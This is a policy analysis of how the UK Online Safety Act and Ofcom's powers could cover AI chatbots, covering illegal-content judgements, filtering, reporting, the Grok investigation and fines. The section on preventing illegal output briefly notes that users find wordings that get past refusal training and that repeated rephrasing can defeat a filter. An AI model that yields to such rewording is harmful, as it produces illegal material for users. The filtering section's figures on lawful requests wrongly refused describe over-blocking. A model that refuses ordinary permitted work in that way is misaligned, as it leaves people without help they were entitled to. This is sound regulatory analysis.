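The terms of service must explain how the provider protects people from illegal content, and must address terrorism, child sexual abuse and other priority content separately. They must also describe any technology the provider uses to look for such content, including when it runs and how it works. A chatbot company would have to decide how much detail to give, since a full account of its filters would help people get round them.

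Search services have lighter duties under section 27. They must minimise the risk of users encountering priority illegal content, or other illegal content the service knows about, in search results. Section 27 does not cover criminal use of the service, and neither does the risk assessment for search services, so section 10 is the better starting point for standalone chatbots.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* also gives every user-to-user provider duties on reports, complaints, freedom of expression and privacy. Users must be able to report illegal content easily, and so must people who appear in the content but do not use the service. Users must be able to complain if they think the provider wrongly removed their content or suspended their account. Chatbot users would more often complain that the chatbot had refused a lawful request, which is neither a removal nor a suspension, so ministers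 would need to add such refusals to the grounds for complaint.

When choosing safety measures, providers must have particular regard to users' freedom of expression within the law and to privacy law. This duty requires them to take both seriously, but it does not stop them from deciding that safety matters more in a given case.

### Codes of practice and alternative measures

The safety duties are general, and Ofcom's codes of practice set out specific measures for meeting them. A provider that adopts the measures recommended for its kind of service is treated as having met the relevant duty. It then does not have to argue about what "proportionate" means, which is the main reason most providers will follow a code.

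A provider can also meet a duty through measures other than those in the code. It must then record which of the code's measures it has not adopted, what it does instead and why that is enough. Ofcom must consider whether the alternative covers the relevant areas of the service and protects expression and privacy. In a September announcement on intimate images, Ofcom (2026) said that platforms not using the recommended technology must prove that they limit the spread of such images by "other equally effective means". A company may find this hard to prove without testing both methods.

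No code yet deals with content that a standalone chatbot generates for one person. Schedule 4 to the Act bars Ofcom from recommending technology that proactively analyses user-generated content communicated privately. If the regulations treated a user's prompts as such content, a future code could not recommend a filter that scans them. It could still recommend changes to the model, and perhaps filters on the model's answers. Ministers could lift the restriction for AI services, but they should have to justify doing so because people discuss very private matters with chatbots.

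### Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is illegal

Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines illegal content as content that amounts to a relevant offence. Content does so if it is an offence to use, possess, view, access, publish or disseminate it. OSA Network's *Annex D illegal content judgements guidance* points out that content on its own is not an offence, but behaviour linked to it can be.

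The relevant offences are the priority offences and other offences whose victims are individuals, with exceptions that include intellectual property infringement and offences about performing a service without the right qualifications. So a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted novel or gives medical advice without a medical qualification does not produce illegal content for that reason alone.

Under section 192, in *Part 11 Supplementary and general*, providers must treat content as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. Ofcom's *Illegal content judgements guidance* therefore divides the question into conduct, state of mind and defences. The confidence required is lower than in a criminal trial, according to Ofcom's *Annex 10 illegal harms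 consultation*, a draft of the same guidance.

Child abuse images are the easiest content to judge because possessing one is normally an offence, so the provider does not have to consider the chatbot's intent. Content that encourages suicide is much harder to judge because the offence requires an intention to encourage or assist another person's suicide, and a chatbot has no intentions in law.

Under section 59 of the Act, content generated by a bot can amount to an offence, and section 192 requires the provider to consider the state of mind of a person "who may be assumed to control the bot". If the provider knows who controls it, that person's state of mind may count instead. The rule works well for a spam bot on a social network, since somebody set it up for a purpose, but it is unclear who controls a standalone chatbot.

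A companion app might encourage a user to commit suicide. If the company counts as the chatbot's controller, the message is probably not illegal content, because the company did not intend it. If the user counts as the controller, it is not illegal content either, because the user has not encouraged another person. Treating the user as the controller makes more sense for fraud, where a request for a fake letter from a bank may reveal the user's dishonest purpose.

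The provider could instead ask what a person who wrote the same reply in the same conversation would have intended. Someone who urged a suicidal stranger to go ahead tonight would clearly have meant to encourage suicide. The words "may be assumed" give this reading some support, and it is the only one of the three that protects the user of the companion app. Under this reading, a threatening letter written at a crime writer's request also need not count as illegal content, because section 192 requires providers to use all the relevant information reasonably available to them. For a chatbot's provider, that may include the whole conversation, with the earlier messages about the plot.

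Ministers could settle the point in the regulations, because their power to amend the Act's provisions on bots covers both section 59 and section 192. For AI-generated material, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also uses section 216A to drop the existing limit to user-generated content, so a chatbot's answer does not have to be treated as something the user wrote.

The definition of illegal content in section 59 may need a further change to deal with intimate images of adults. Making one without consent has been a crime since February 2026, but the definition does not mention making content. If the man in the earlier example generates a naked picture of his colleague and keeps it to himself, he has committed an offence. Yet the picture may not be illegal content unless "using" an image includes making it or another offence applies. Ministers could amend the definition to remove the doubt.

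### Stopping illegal output before anyone sees it

Social networks usually prevent illegal content by catching posts as users upload them. A chatbot's provider can intervene at more points, starting with the model's training.

The developer can remove abuse images and other sexual images from the training data. This limits what the model learns to generate, but a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult nudity may still be able to combine the two. A small company that rents its model has to rely on the developer to do this filtering.

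Developers also train a model to refuse by showing it many requests and rewarding it for declining the illegal ones and answering the rest. A well-trained model can take account of context, such as whether a question about poison comes from a worried parent. But users keep finding wordings that get round this training, and a company can accidentally weaken its effect when adapting the model for its own app.

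A classifier is a separate model that sorts text or images into categories. A prompt classifier checks the request before the chatbot answers, and an output classifier checks the answer, which helps when a harmless-looking request produces something illegal. The provider can hold back an image until the check is complete. Text usually appears a few words at a time, so the provider must either delay it or accept that the user may read part of an answer before the classifier stops it. A classifier that checks only one message at a time will miss a conversation that becomes dangerous gradually.

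Hash matching compares images with a database of known ones. Ofcom explains that the software converts a harmful image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and looks for attempts to upload the same or a similar image. An image generator could use it to stop someone uploading a known abuse image to alter it. Hash matching would not have stopped the man with the photograph of his colleague, because the original was an ordinary picture and the altered version was new.

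The provider can warn, restrict or suspend users who keep trying to get illegal content from the chatbot, and section 10 expressly mentions blocking users as a possible measure. These measures do little on services that people can use without an account, or where a suspended user can quickly open another one.

None of these measures is enough alone. If a provider relied only on refusal training, anyone who found a new wording that got past it could generate illegal material. With only an output classifier, the model would still readily produce such material, and users would receive whatever the classifier missed.

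### How many lawful requests a filter would stop

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million prompts a day, and 1 in 100,000 asks for illegal content. The provider's filter detects 99% of these prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It therefore flags 99 of the 100 prompts that ask for illegal content, along with about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900. Only about 1% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all prompts correctly.

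In the example, the provider turns away about 100 lawful requests for every illegal one it stops. This illustrates the objection that duties to prevent illegal content lead companies to block far too much. Open Rights Group's *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill* examined whether a duty to stop users from encountering certain content was lawful. It observed that the bill did not expressly require automated screening but assumed that providers would use it.

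False alarms are concentrated on certain subjects, so a crime novelist or a survivor of abuse might have requests refused every day, even though only 1 lawful prompt in 1,000 is wrongly refused overall. At that average rate, someone who sends ten prompts a day would meet a wrong refusal about once every 100 days and could often rephrase the question, so one could argue that a wrong refusal usually does little harm.

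Another reply is that the proportion of correct flags depends on the service and on how the provider uses the filter:

| Situation | Correct flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 prompts is illegal | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Second check on every flagged prompt | 94 | 200 | 32% |

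The same filter is much easier to justify on an app that attracts many people looking for illegal images. On a general-purpose assistant, the filter would need a false alarm rate 100 times lower for the same share of its flags to be correct. The last row assumes that the second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones, independently of the first check. The second check removes almost all the false alarms, but it raises the number of missed illegal prompts from one a day to six.

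A second check also makes human review practical. If each flag took two minutes to review, the flags in the original example would take about 337 hours a day without the second check and about ten hours with it. Reviewers would still have to read lawful private conversations, so the provider should show them no more than they need.

The action taken after a flag matters most. Refusing one request on weak evidence may be proportionate when the possible harm is severe. But a flag with a 1% chance of being right is not, by itself, reasonable grounds to infer that a user has committed an offence, and it would be a very poor basis for suspending an account or calling the police.

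Suspending users only after repeated flags would still affect many innocent people. Suppose the 10 million prompts come from a million users who each send ten a day, and the provider suspends anyone flagged three times in a month. Even if the errors were completely random, about 3,600 innocent users would reach three flags every month. Repetition still matters, though, because a determined user can keep rephrasing a request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried 100 wordings would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated flags are therefore a good reason to have a person review an account, but not to close it automatically.

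Over-blocking is a convincing objection to automatic punishment and to broad filters for minor offences. It is a much weaker objection to a filter for child abuse images that refuses a request, tells the user why and offers a way to complain. Providers should have to measure their false alarms as well as the illegal content they miss, because a company that fears only Ofcom has a reason to ignore false alarms.

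The Act already provides for standards of accuracy in one situation, when Ofcom orders a user-to-user or search service to use accredited technology against terrorism or child abuse content. Ofcom (2023), in an implementation timetable last updated in July 2026, reports that it sent the government its advice on minimum standards in May. Before Ofcom can issue such orders, the secretary of state must approve the standards, and Ofcom or another body must accredit technologies that meet them. Section 216A allows ministers to extend this power to AI services.

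### Removing a reply that someone has already read

A duty to remove illegal content quickly can still be useful when the only reader of a chatbot's reply has already seen it, but the provider has to do different things to meet the duty.

The reply may remain in the user's saved chats, and the chatbot may refer back to it or store it in a memory that influences later conversations. The provider should remove it from all of these places. If the user has published the conversation in a gallery or created a link to it, the provider needs to remove those copies too, and the ordinary takedown duty works as Parliament intended for them. The provider cannot remove a picture that the user has saved to a phone.

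For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to taking down a post is to stop the system from giving the same illegal answer again, by blocking the request, adjusting the filter or retraining the model. If a provider only deletes the reported replies, the chatbot can still give the same answer to the next person who asks. The regulations could state this explicitly, for example by requiring providers to investigate and fix the cause of any serious failure within a reasonable time.

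If a chatbot has encouraged a user to end their life, showing that person where to get support, or having a trained member of staff respond, may matter more than deleting the message. Section 10 already lists "user support measures" among the areas where providers may need to act.

Providers must take care not to destroy evidence. The police may need an abuse image or a conversation with a child, and a bereaved family may want to know what a chatbot said. A provider can block the user's access to the material and, if the law allows, keep a restricted copy for a limited period. Keeping every conversation in case it becomes useful would be much harder to reconcile with the duty on privacy.

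### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The 2026 Act adds a deadline for removing intimate images shared without consent. Platform providers must remove a reported image as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the report. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) identifies section 100(2) as the source of this duty. According to the *Delegated powers memorandum*, the duty also covers content that is the same or substantially the same as the reported image. Search services have a corresponding duty to stop people from encountering the image in their results.

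A valid report must contain a declaration that the content is an intimate image shared without consent, a declaration that the person reporting is its subject or is acting for them, enough information to find the content, and contact details. The provider does not have to act if it considers either declaration wrong. Ministers can add requirements by regulations, for instance to make false reporting harder.

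The wording recorded in Hansard requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take the content down. A platform would not necessarily break the law by missing the deadline once because of an unusual fault, but it probably would if it had nobody to handle reports at weekends.

The start date for the 48-hour rule is less clear than some announcements suggest. The provisions of the 2026 Act come into force at different times, and neither the government's memorandum nor Ofcom's September announcement gives a date for this one. Ofcom promised in September to consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect the rule.

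Section 216A would let ministers give AI services a similar duty, but that duty would seldom help with images that stay in a private session. The woman in the photograph would not know that her colleague had made a naked picture of her, and could not tell the provider where to find it. The rule also defines an intimate image by reference to the offence of sharing one, so a picture its maker has shown to nobody might not qualify. If the woman did find out, the most useful remedy would be to stop the service from making more pictures of her. Removing "substantially the same" content might not achieve that, because an image generator can produce a different picture each time.

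### Ofcom's code changes of September and November 2026

Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's illegal content codes for user-to-user services have recommended hash matching for intimate images. Ofcom announced this decision in May that year, earlier than originally planned, and submitted the amendments to the secretary of state on 15 May. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) then lay before Parliament for the usual 40 days.

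Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) describes matching as a way to find images so that the provider can then make an illegal content judgement. A match alone does not settle whether an image is illegal. Ofcom focused first on pornography and messaging services, where it considers the risk especially high. By 26 October it had contacted 25 services. Several had begun to install the matching system run by StopNCII, which lets people create a fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device without sharing the image itself. Several others had blocked visitors from the UK.

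These measures can limit the spread of a deepfake if someone has added its fingerprint to the database, but they don't stop an image generator from making it.

The package Ofcom submitted on 16 November 2026 does more to address new images because it includes a new code. The code's title, listed in *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, refers to proactive technologies for "unknown content", meaning material not already in a database. Most AI-generated images are unknown in this sense when they first appear. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that the rules require platforms to tackle AI-generated child abuse material.

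The changes are still drafts in December 2026, although Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) described the package as "strengthened new rules". They cannot come into force before 2027, because Parliament's 40 days are still running and a code normally takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it. The new code applies only to user-to-user services, so it could require a social network to look for abuse images made by a standalone chatbot while the chatbot's provider still had no illegal content duty.

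### Reporting child abuse material

User-to-user services have had to report child sexual exploitation and abuse to the National Crime Agency (NCA) since 7 April 2026, because the police may never hear about the person who made an abuse image if a service only removes it. Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content* explains that the duty applies to services of any size and covers grooming as well as images. It will apply to search services later, so a chatbot that is only a search service does not have to report yet.

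A provider must report content it has detected unless someone has already reported it to a similar foreign agency. UK companies must report all such content, while overseas companies must report only material with a link to the UK, such as the location of the suspect or victim. Many American companies already report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes UK cases to the NCA, and they should not report the same material twice. The *Online Safety Act 2023* limits the duty to content detected after it came into force.

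The reporting duty does not require anyone to look for abuse material. A company that never checked its service would have little to report, though it might be breaking its safety duties. On a standalone chatbot, usually only the person who asked for an image sees it, so the duty would produce few reports without some form of detection.

The power to extend this duty to AI services expressly covers AI-generated abuse material, but section 216A does not mention a real photograph that someone uploads to a standalone image editor to alter it. Such a photograph may show a child in danger now, so it could be more urgent than anything the model generates. Ministers could probably cover it under their general power to reduce the criminal use of AI services, but they would have to write that into the regulations.

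They would also have to decide what counts as detection. The provider of the companion app in the earlier example blocked 1,900 requests for abuse images in a year and found 14 images that had passed its filters. It should clearly report the 14 images to the NCA. A blocked request produces no image, and some of the 1,900 may be false alarms, but the police would want to know about a user who had made 200 such requests. Requiring a report for every flag would make such cases hard to find, because at the error rate in the filtering example, the NCA would receive 10,000 mistaken reports a day from one chatbot. A better rule would require providers to report confirmed images and serious, repeated attempts to make them, after a person had checked the evidence.

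## How Ofcom investigates a provider

Ofcom can investigate providers of user-to-user, search and pornography services that may have broken their duties under the Online Safety Act. Ministers can use section 216A to extend these powers to standalone chatbots but have not yet done so. Ofcom's current cases are the best guide to how it would use the powers against chatbot providers. The most important is its investigation of X over Grok, which began on 12 January 2026 and was still open in early December.

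### How Ofcom learns of a problem

Ofcom hears about possible failures from users, journalists, charities, the police and other regulators. The Act also lets eligible organisations bring a "super-complaint" about a feature or practice that causes significant harm. A super-complaint normally concerns several services, but it can concern just one if the matter is particularly important or affects many people.

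Ofcom also looks for problems itself. It runs enforcement programmes into whole sectors, such as the one on age checks for pornography opened in January 2025. Its researchers also test services. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), last updated in August 2026, describes plans to check whether a small number of platforms comply with section 10, the duty to protect users from illegal content. The researchers may use accounts that the platform cannot trace to Ofcom, so that it cannot treat them differently from other users.

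Ofcom can use individual complaints as evidence about a company's systems, but it does not rule on the complaints themselves. When it opened the X case, Ofcom said that it was "not a censor" and that it did not tell platforms which posts or accounts to take down.

### Collecting the evidence

Ofcom gets most of its evidence through information notices, which are legally binding demands under section 100 of the Act. It can send one to the provider or to anyone else who appears to have relevant information, which could include the developer of a model that the provider rents. It can also require a provider to let it watch a system working in real time, or to run a test while Ofcom watches. Ofcom calls accurate, complete and timely answers "fundamental to our job as a regulator", and it can fine a company that does not give them.

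Once Ofcom opens an investigation, it can require the provider's managers and employees to attend an interview. It can also commission a report from an outside expert, called a "skilled person" in the Act, and make the provider pay for it. An expert might examine how a company trained its filters, for example, if Ofcom's staff lacked the knowledge or time. Ofcom can also inspect premises and carry out audits, though inspections are less useful against a company with no offices in the UK.

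### From opening a case to an appeal

Ofcom often asks a company for an explanation before deciding whether to investigate. Opening an investigation does not mean Ofcom has found a breach, and it may close the case if the evidence is weak or the company fixes the problem.

If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that the provider has broken a duty, it can issue a provisional notice of contravention. The notice sets out the suspected breach, the evidence and what Ofcom proposes to do. The provider can reply with its own arguments and evidence. After considering the reply, Ofcom can issue a confirmation decision if it is satisfied that the breach took place. The decision can require the provider to take specific steps and can impose a fine.

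The evidence Ofcom needs depends on the duty. It could prove a breach of the risk assessment duty by showing, for example, that the assessment was late, left out a kind of illegal content or had no evidence behind its ratings. For the safety duty, it must show that the provider's measures fell short of what was proportionate. A few illegal pictures would not be enough to prove this. A provider that has adopted the relevant measures in Ofcom's codes also has a strong defence.

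The provider can appeal against a confirmation decision to the Upper Tribunal. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, but does not decide the whole case again. If it finds a serious error, it can quash the decision and send it back to Ofcom. Ofcom could therefore be right about the facts and still lose if it had not given the provider a fair hearing.

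### What is harder with a chatbot

Anyone can look for illegal posts on a public social network, but usually only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Ofcom would therefore have to rely much more on the company's records, such as saved conversations, blocked requests and safety tests. A company that deletes conversations quickly to protect privacy also deletes much of that evidence. If the conversations are kept, Ofcom may have to read innocent people's private conversations, though it could reduce this intrusion by asking for totals and small samples first.

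Chatbots also give different answers to the same request, and a long conversation can change how they behave. The companion app from the earlier risk assessment encouraged suicide in about one of every 200 test conversations. If Ofcom held 100 similar conversations with the app, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no failure. It would need about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Automated testing could make this practical. In summer 2026 Ofcom planned to send queries to generative AI models through APIs, the connections that let one program use another, and check whether the models produced content harmful to children. The research was for a report on such content, not for enforcement, but Ofcom could use a similar method in an investigation. Ofcom would still have to test the finished app as well as the model.

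By the time Ofcom starts testing, the provider may have replaced the model. Ofcom can test the new version to find out whether a fix works, but to establish how the old one behaved, it needs records from the time or a preserved copy of the old system.

Even a reliable measure of the chatbot's failures would not be enough to show whether the provider had broken its duty. As in a case about a poor risk assessment, the most useful evidence may be what the provider already knew and how it responded.

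### The investigation of X over Grok

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. X met the deadline, but Simmons & Simmons say its answer did not satisfy Ofcom, which opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said it was "vital" that Ofcom finish quickly because the public and the victims would not accept any delay, according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*.

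The investigation initially covered duties in seven sections of the Act. On illegal content, Ofcom wanted to know whether X had properly assessed the risk, taken steps to keep intimate images and child abuse material away from users, and removed such material quickly. It was also examining X's reporting and complaints procedures and its regard for users' privacy. On children's safety, it was examining X's risk assessment and its age checks for pornography.

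One of the simpler questions is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. If it gave Grok powerful new image tools without doing so, Ofcom could find a breach without judging any images. But outsiders can't tell how strong this part of the case is. In *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace*, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026) pointed out that the secrecy around risk assessments made the investigation's progress hard to predict. They also thought Ofcom's earlier comments on the quality of platforms' assessments did not suggest a quick process.

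On 15 January, Ofcom reported that X said it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. Ofcom welcomed this but continued the investigation, because a company that fixes a problem may still have broken the law beforehand. Ofcom sent X binding information requests the following week, and more later.

In its update of 3 February, Ofcom said that investigations of this kind typically take months. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography, but it could not investigate the illegal images made in the standalone Grok service, which the illegal content duties did not cover. *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's response to a freedom of information request received in January, confirmed that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI.

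Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's researchers were to observe both during February and March, using its own accounts and devices. X had already announced its changes by then, so the audit could test the new safeguards but was a poor way to find out how Grok had behaved at the start of the year.

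Ofcom has also been dealing with X over hate and terrorist content, separately from the Grok case. On 15 May it accepted X's commitments on how quickly X would review users' reports of such content. Ofcom (2026) said X would provide performance data every quarter for a year. Ofcom's update of 14 October included both X's first report and the latest news on Grok. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removed hate and terrorist content, although X was responding to reports faster.

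In the Grok case, Ofcom announced on the same day that it was narrowing the investigation to illegal content. It had found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could open pornography that X had put behind an age check, but only under specific conditions. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had broken its duties on children's safety, without making a finding. Ofcom said it might return to those duties if new information emerged.

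Narrowing the case makes sense, because the scandal was mainly about illegal pictures of women and children. But after nine months of investigation, the public still does not know whether X met its duties to keep children away from pornography.

Six days later Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that X was a good early example of a company that had changed its behaviour. X had changed its age checks and its handling of reports, but Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law over the Grok images. The investigation was still open on 2 December, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice. Ofcom had said in October that it was gathering more evidence and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

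### Undress.cc and Joi.com

A smaller case, against a "nudification" site, went through every stage to a final decision. On 9 May 2025 Ofcom opened an investigation into Itai Tech, which ran Undress.cc, because the site did not appear to check users' ages. *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that Ofcom sent an information notice on 24 June and widened the investigation when the company did not reply. Ofcom issued a provisional notice on 17 September and gave Itai Tech 20 working days to respond. The company then supplied the missing information.

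On 20 November Ofcom decided that Itai Tech had broken the age-check duty and the duty to answer the information notice, and fined it for each. Itai Tech blocked UK visitors and paid the fines, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026.

Ofcom was enforcing only the age-check rules, so the decision did not address the harm to people whose photographs users had uploaded. Blocking UK visitors protected those people more than an age check would have, but only from UK users who did not bypass the block.

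On the day it closed that case, Ofcom opened one against Novi, which provides the companion chatbot service Joi.com. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) raises concerns that Joi.com might not have effective age checks for pornography and that Novi might not have kept a written record of whether children could access the service.

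Ofcom is investigating Joi.com under section 12 of the Act, which applies to user-to-user services, so it appears to believe that the site's users can encounter each other's content. The case could therefore help clarify when a companion platform is a user-to-user service. It does not cover whether Joi.com's characters encourage suicide or manipulate lonely adults. The investigation was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

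### The complaint that Ofcom is too slow

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into the Act on 27 July 2026, citing evidence that the Act was "not working as well as it should" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny*). In its notice of a September hearing with Ofcom's executives, UK Parliament mentioned criticism of Ofcom's "slow" and "reactive" approach.

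Ofcom replied in writing that it has to consult on its policies, base decisions on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond. It also said it was looking for ways to work faster. Smith, who quotes this reply, thinks it fairly describes what happens when Parliament leaves a regulator to write much of the detail. Ofcom was always likely to take years because it had dozens of documents to write and consult on.

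Ofcom's explanation accounts well for the slow start of the regime, but less well for the length of an investigation. Ofcom does not have to consult the public before deciding whether X broke the law, and its codes on illegal content were already in force when the Grok scandal began. The duty to hear the company's reply does not explain much of the delay either, because X gets its formal right to reply only after a provisional notice. The need for evidence is the only substantial reason Ofcom gives that applies to the first 11 months of the case.

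Other investigations give some idea of how long this should take. Ofcom took about eight months to close its case against the pornography provider Duplanto, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ofcom investigation into Duplanto's compliance*. It closed its case against another pornography provider, Trendio, after the company showed it was making good-faith efforts to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closes investigation into Trendio's compliance with age assurance obligations*. The case against the file-sharing service Nippybox, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closed investigation into Nippybox*, is a closer comparison with X's because it concerned illegal content.

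| Provider or service | Subject | Opened | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Trendio | Age checks | 31 July 2025 | Closed 19 November 2025 | 111 |
| Itai Tech | Age checks and information notice | 9 May 2025 | Breach found 20 November 2025 | 195 |
| Duplanto | Age checks | 30 July 2025 | Closed 30 March 2026 | 243 |
| Nippybox | Illegal content | 10 June 2025 | Closed 12 February 2026 | 247 |
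| X | Illegal content; children's safety until October 2026 | 12 January 2026 | Open on 2 December 2026 | 324 so far |

Ofcom issued its provisional notice to Itai Tech after 131 days, even though the company had ignored its questions. X had waited more than twice as long without receiving one. The comparison is a little unfair to Ofcom, because anyone can check whether a pornography site asks for proof of age, whereas the Grok case requires Ofcom to examine the internal decisions and systems of X, a very large social network. Ofcom had also opened investigations into more than 90 platforms by January 2026. Still, it called the Grok case "highest priority". It might have reached a provisional view sooner if it had concentrated on illegal content from the beginning.

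The delay has probably done less harm than its length suggests, because X said it had restricted Grok within three days of the investigation opening. Companies often make changes before Ofcom reaches a finding. In January, Ofcom (2026) said that enforcement action had led Snapchat to improve its risk assessment. But Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* says that AVS, a pornography provider, took steps to introduce effective age checks on its 18 sites only after the final decision.

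A decision on Grok would still be valuable. The victims would learn whether X had broken the law, and other companies might learn what they must do before adding an image generator to a social network. Until then, those companies have to plan without knowing how Ofcom applies the duties to a chatbot that posts in public.

Some of the criticism that Ofcom is too cautious concerns how it reads the Act. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) from 3 November, Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, said the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, complained that Ofcom says platforms don't have to search proactively for illegal content, although section 10 requires them to prevent access to it. Collins has a point about the wording, and it matters even more for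 chatbots because their providers can expect few reports from users.

Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work helped shape the Act, observed that Ofcom's codes focus on subjects the Act specifically mentions, such as removing illegal content and checking ages. If that is how Ofcom works, ministers should state in the regulations that providers must test their models and prevent illegal output, rather than rely on a general duty to make Ofcom act on chatbots. Wright's warning that detailed lists soon go out of date is a reason to keep the general duty as well.

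Ofcom has also asked for more power to act before an investigation ends. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explained that an interim court order against a service takes almost as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026). Griffiths suggested that Parliament could let Ofcom itself require a provider to take temporary action in urgent cases. This would suit chatbots, because a company can often switch off an image tool within hours. But Ofcom would be restricting a service before it had proved a breach, so the power would need a short time limit and a quick way for the provider to challenge it.

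## Penalties and how far they reach

Ofcom's sanctions under the Online Safety Act are fines, orders to change a service and, in serious cases, court orders that cut a service off from UK users or from the companies it relies on. By early October 2026, Ofcom had imposed more than £7 million in fines, of which providers had paid £135,000. It cannot yet use these sanctions over illegal content that a standalone chatbot generates in a private conversation, because the provider has no legal duty covering that content.

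### The maximum fine

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

| Qualifying worldwide revenue | 10% of revenue | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of revenue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| £40 million | £4 million | £18 million | 45% |
| £180 million | £18 million | £18 million | 10% |
| £5 billion | £500 million | £500 million | 10% |

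The two limits are equal for a company with £180 million in annual revenue. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of revenue the smaller the company is, so a start-up earning £1 million a year could in theory be fined 18 times its revenue. This makes some sense for online services, because an app that undresses people in photographs can do great harm while earning very little.

The fixed limit also means that a small company gains little by hiding its accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that 4chan, an American discussion board, did not answer a formal request about its revenue. Ofcom could still have fined it up to £18 million.

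### Which revenue counts

Qualifying worldwide revenue is what a provider earns anywhere in the world from the regulated parts of its services, excluding income from unrelated products. Ofcom also uses it to set the annual fees that fund its online safety work, as SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) explains. Griffiths told the Lords committee that Ofcom therefore already has the figures for the big companies.

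For a company with many products, the maximum fine may be much lower than the company's size suggests. Suppose a technology company earns £5 billion a year, including £300 million from an assistant that counts as a search service. If the company has no other regulated services, the maximum fine is £30 million, not £500 million. If it sells the assistant in a bundle with email and storage, it must divide the subscription income among the products on a reasonable basis, and it has an incentive to attribute as little as possible to the assistant.

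In a corporate group, one company may run the chatbot while another collects the subscriptions. The Act allows Ofcom to hold a provider's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies jointly liable with the provider. The 10% then applies to the group's qualifying revenue, so moving the chatbot into a subsidiary with almost no income does not necessarily reduce the maximum penalty.

### How Ofcom sets the amount

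Ofcom sets the amount of each fine under its Penalty Guidelines. It aims for a sum large enough to deter the provider and others. It considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what harm it caused, how large the provider is and whether the provider cooperated.

Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* compares three fines for missing age checks: £1 million for AVS Group, £800,000 for Kick Online Entertainment and £50,000 for Itai Tech, which ran the "nudification" site Undress.cc. In its decision on Itai Tech, Ofcom said that higher penalties may be appropriate when a breach exposes children to harmful content, but that it would judge each case separately. AVS ran 18 pornography sites, according to NE Herald's *UK's Ofcom imposes first £1mn Online Safety Act fine against porn site*, so the scale of its business may explain some of the difference in fines.

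Ofcom can add a daily penalty if the provider does not comply after the decision. In March 2026 it set three daily penalties for 4chan, totalling £800 a day. They could run for at most 60 days, adding up to £48,000 to a fine of £520,000. By comparison, Ofcom (2026) fined Youngtek Solutions £500,000 for running four pornography sites without proper age checks for about 60 days, equivalent to more than £8,000 a day.

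A daily penalty this small puts little pressure on a company that earns more than £800 a day from the feature Ofcom wants it to change. After the 60 days, a company that still hasn't complied incurs no more penalties unless Ofcom takes further action.

Ofcom passes the money from fines to the Treasury, so the woman whose colleague made a naked picture of her would receive nothing from a fine on the image generator's provider.

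### The fines so far

| Date | Provider | Fines | Paid by 6 October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 4chan | £20,000 for withholding information | No |
| November 2025 | Itai Tech | £50,000 for age checks; £5,000 for withholding information | Yes |
| Late 2025 | AVS Group | £1 million for age checks; £50,000 for withholding information | No |
| February 2026 | Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 for age checks; £30,000 for a further breach | No |
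| February 2026 | 8579 LLC | £1.35 million for age checks; £50,000 for a further breach | No |
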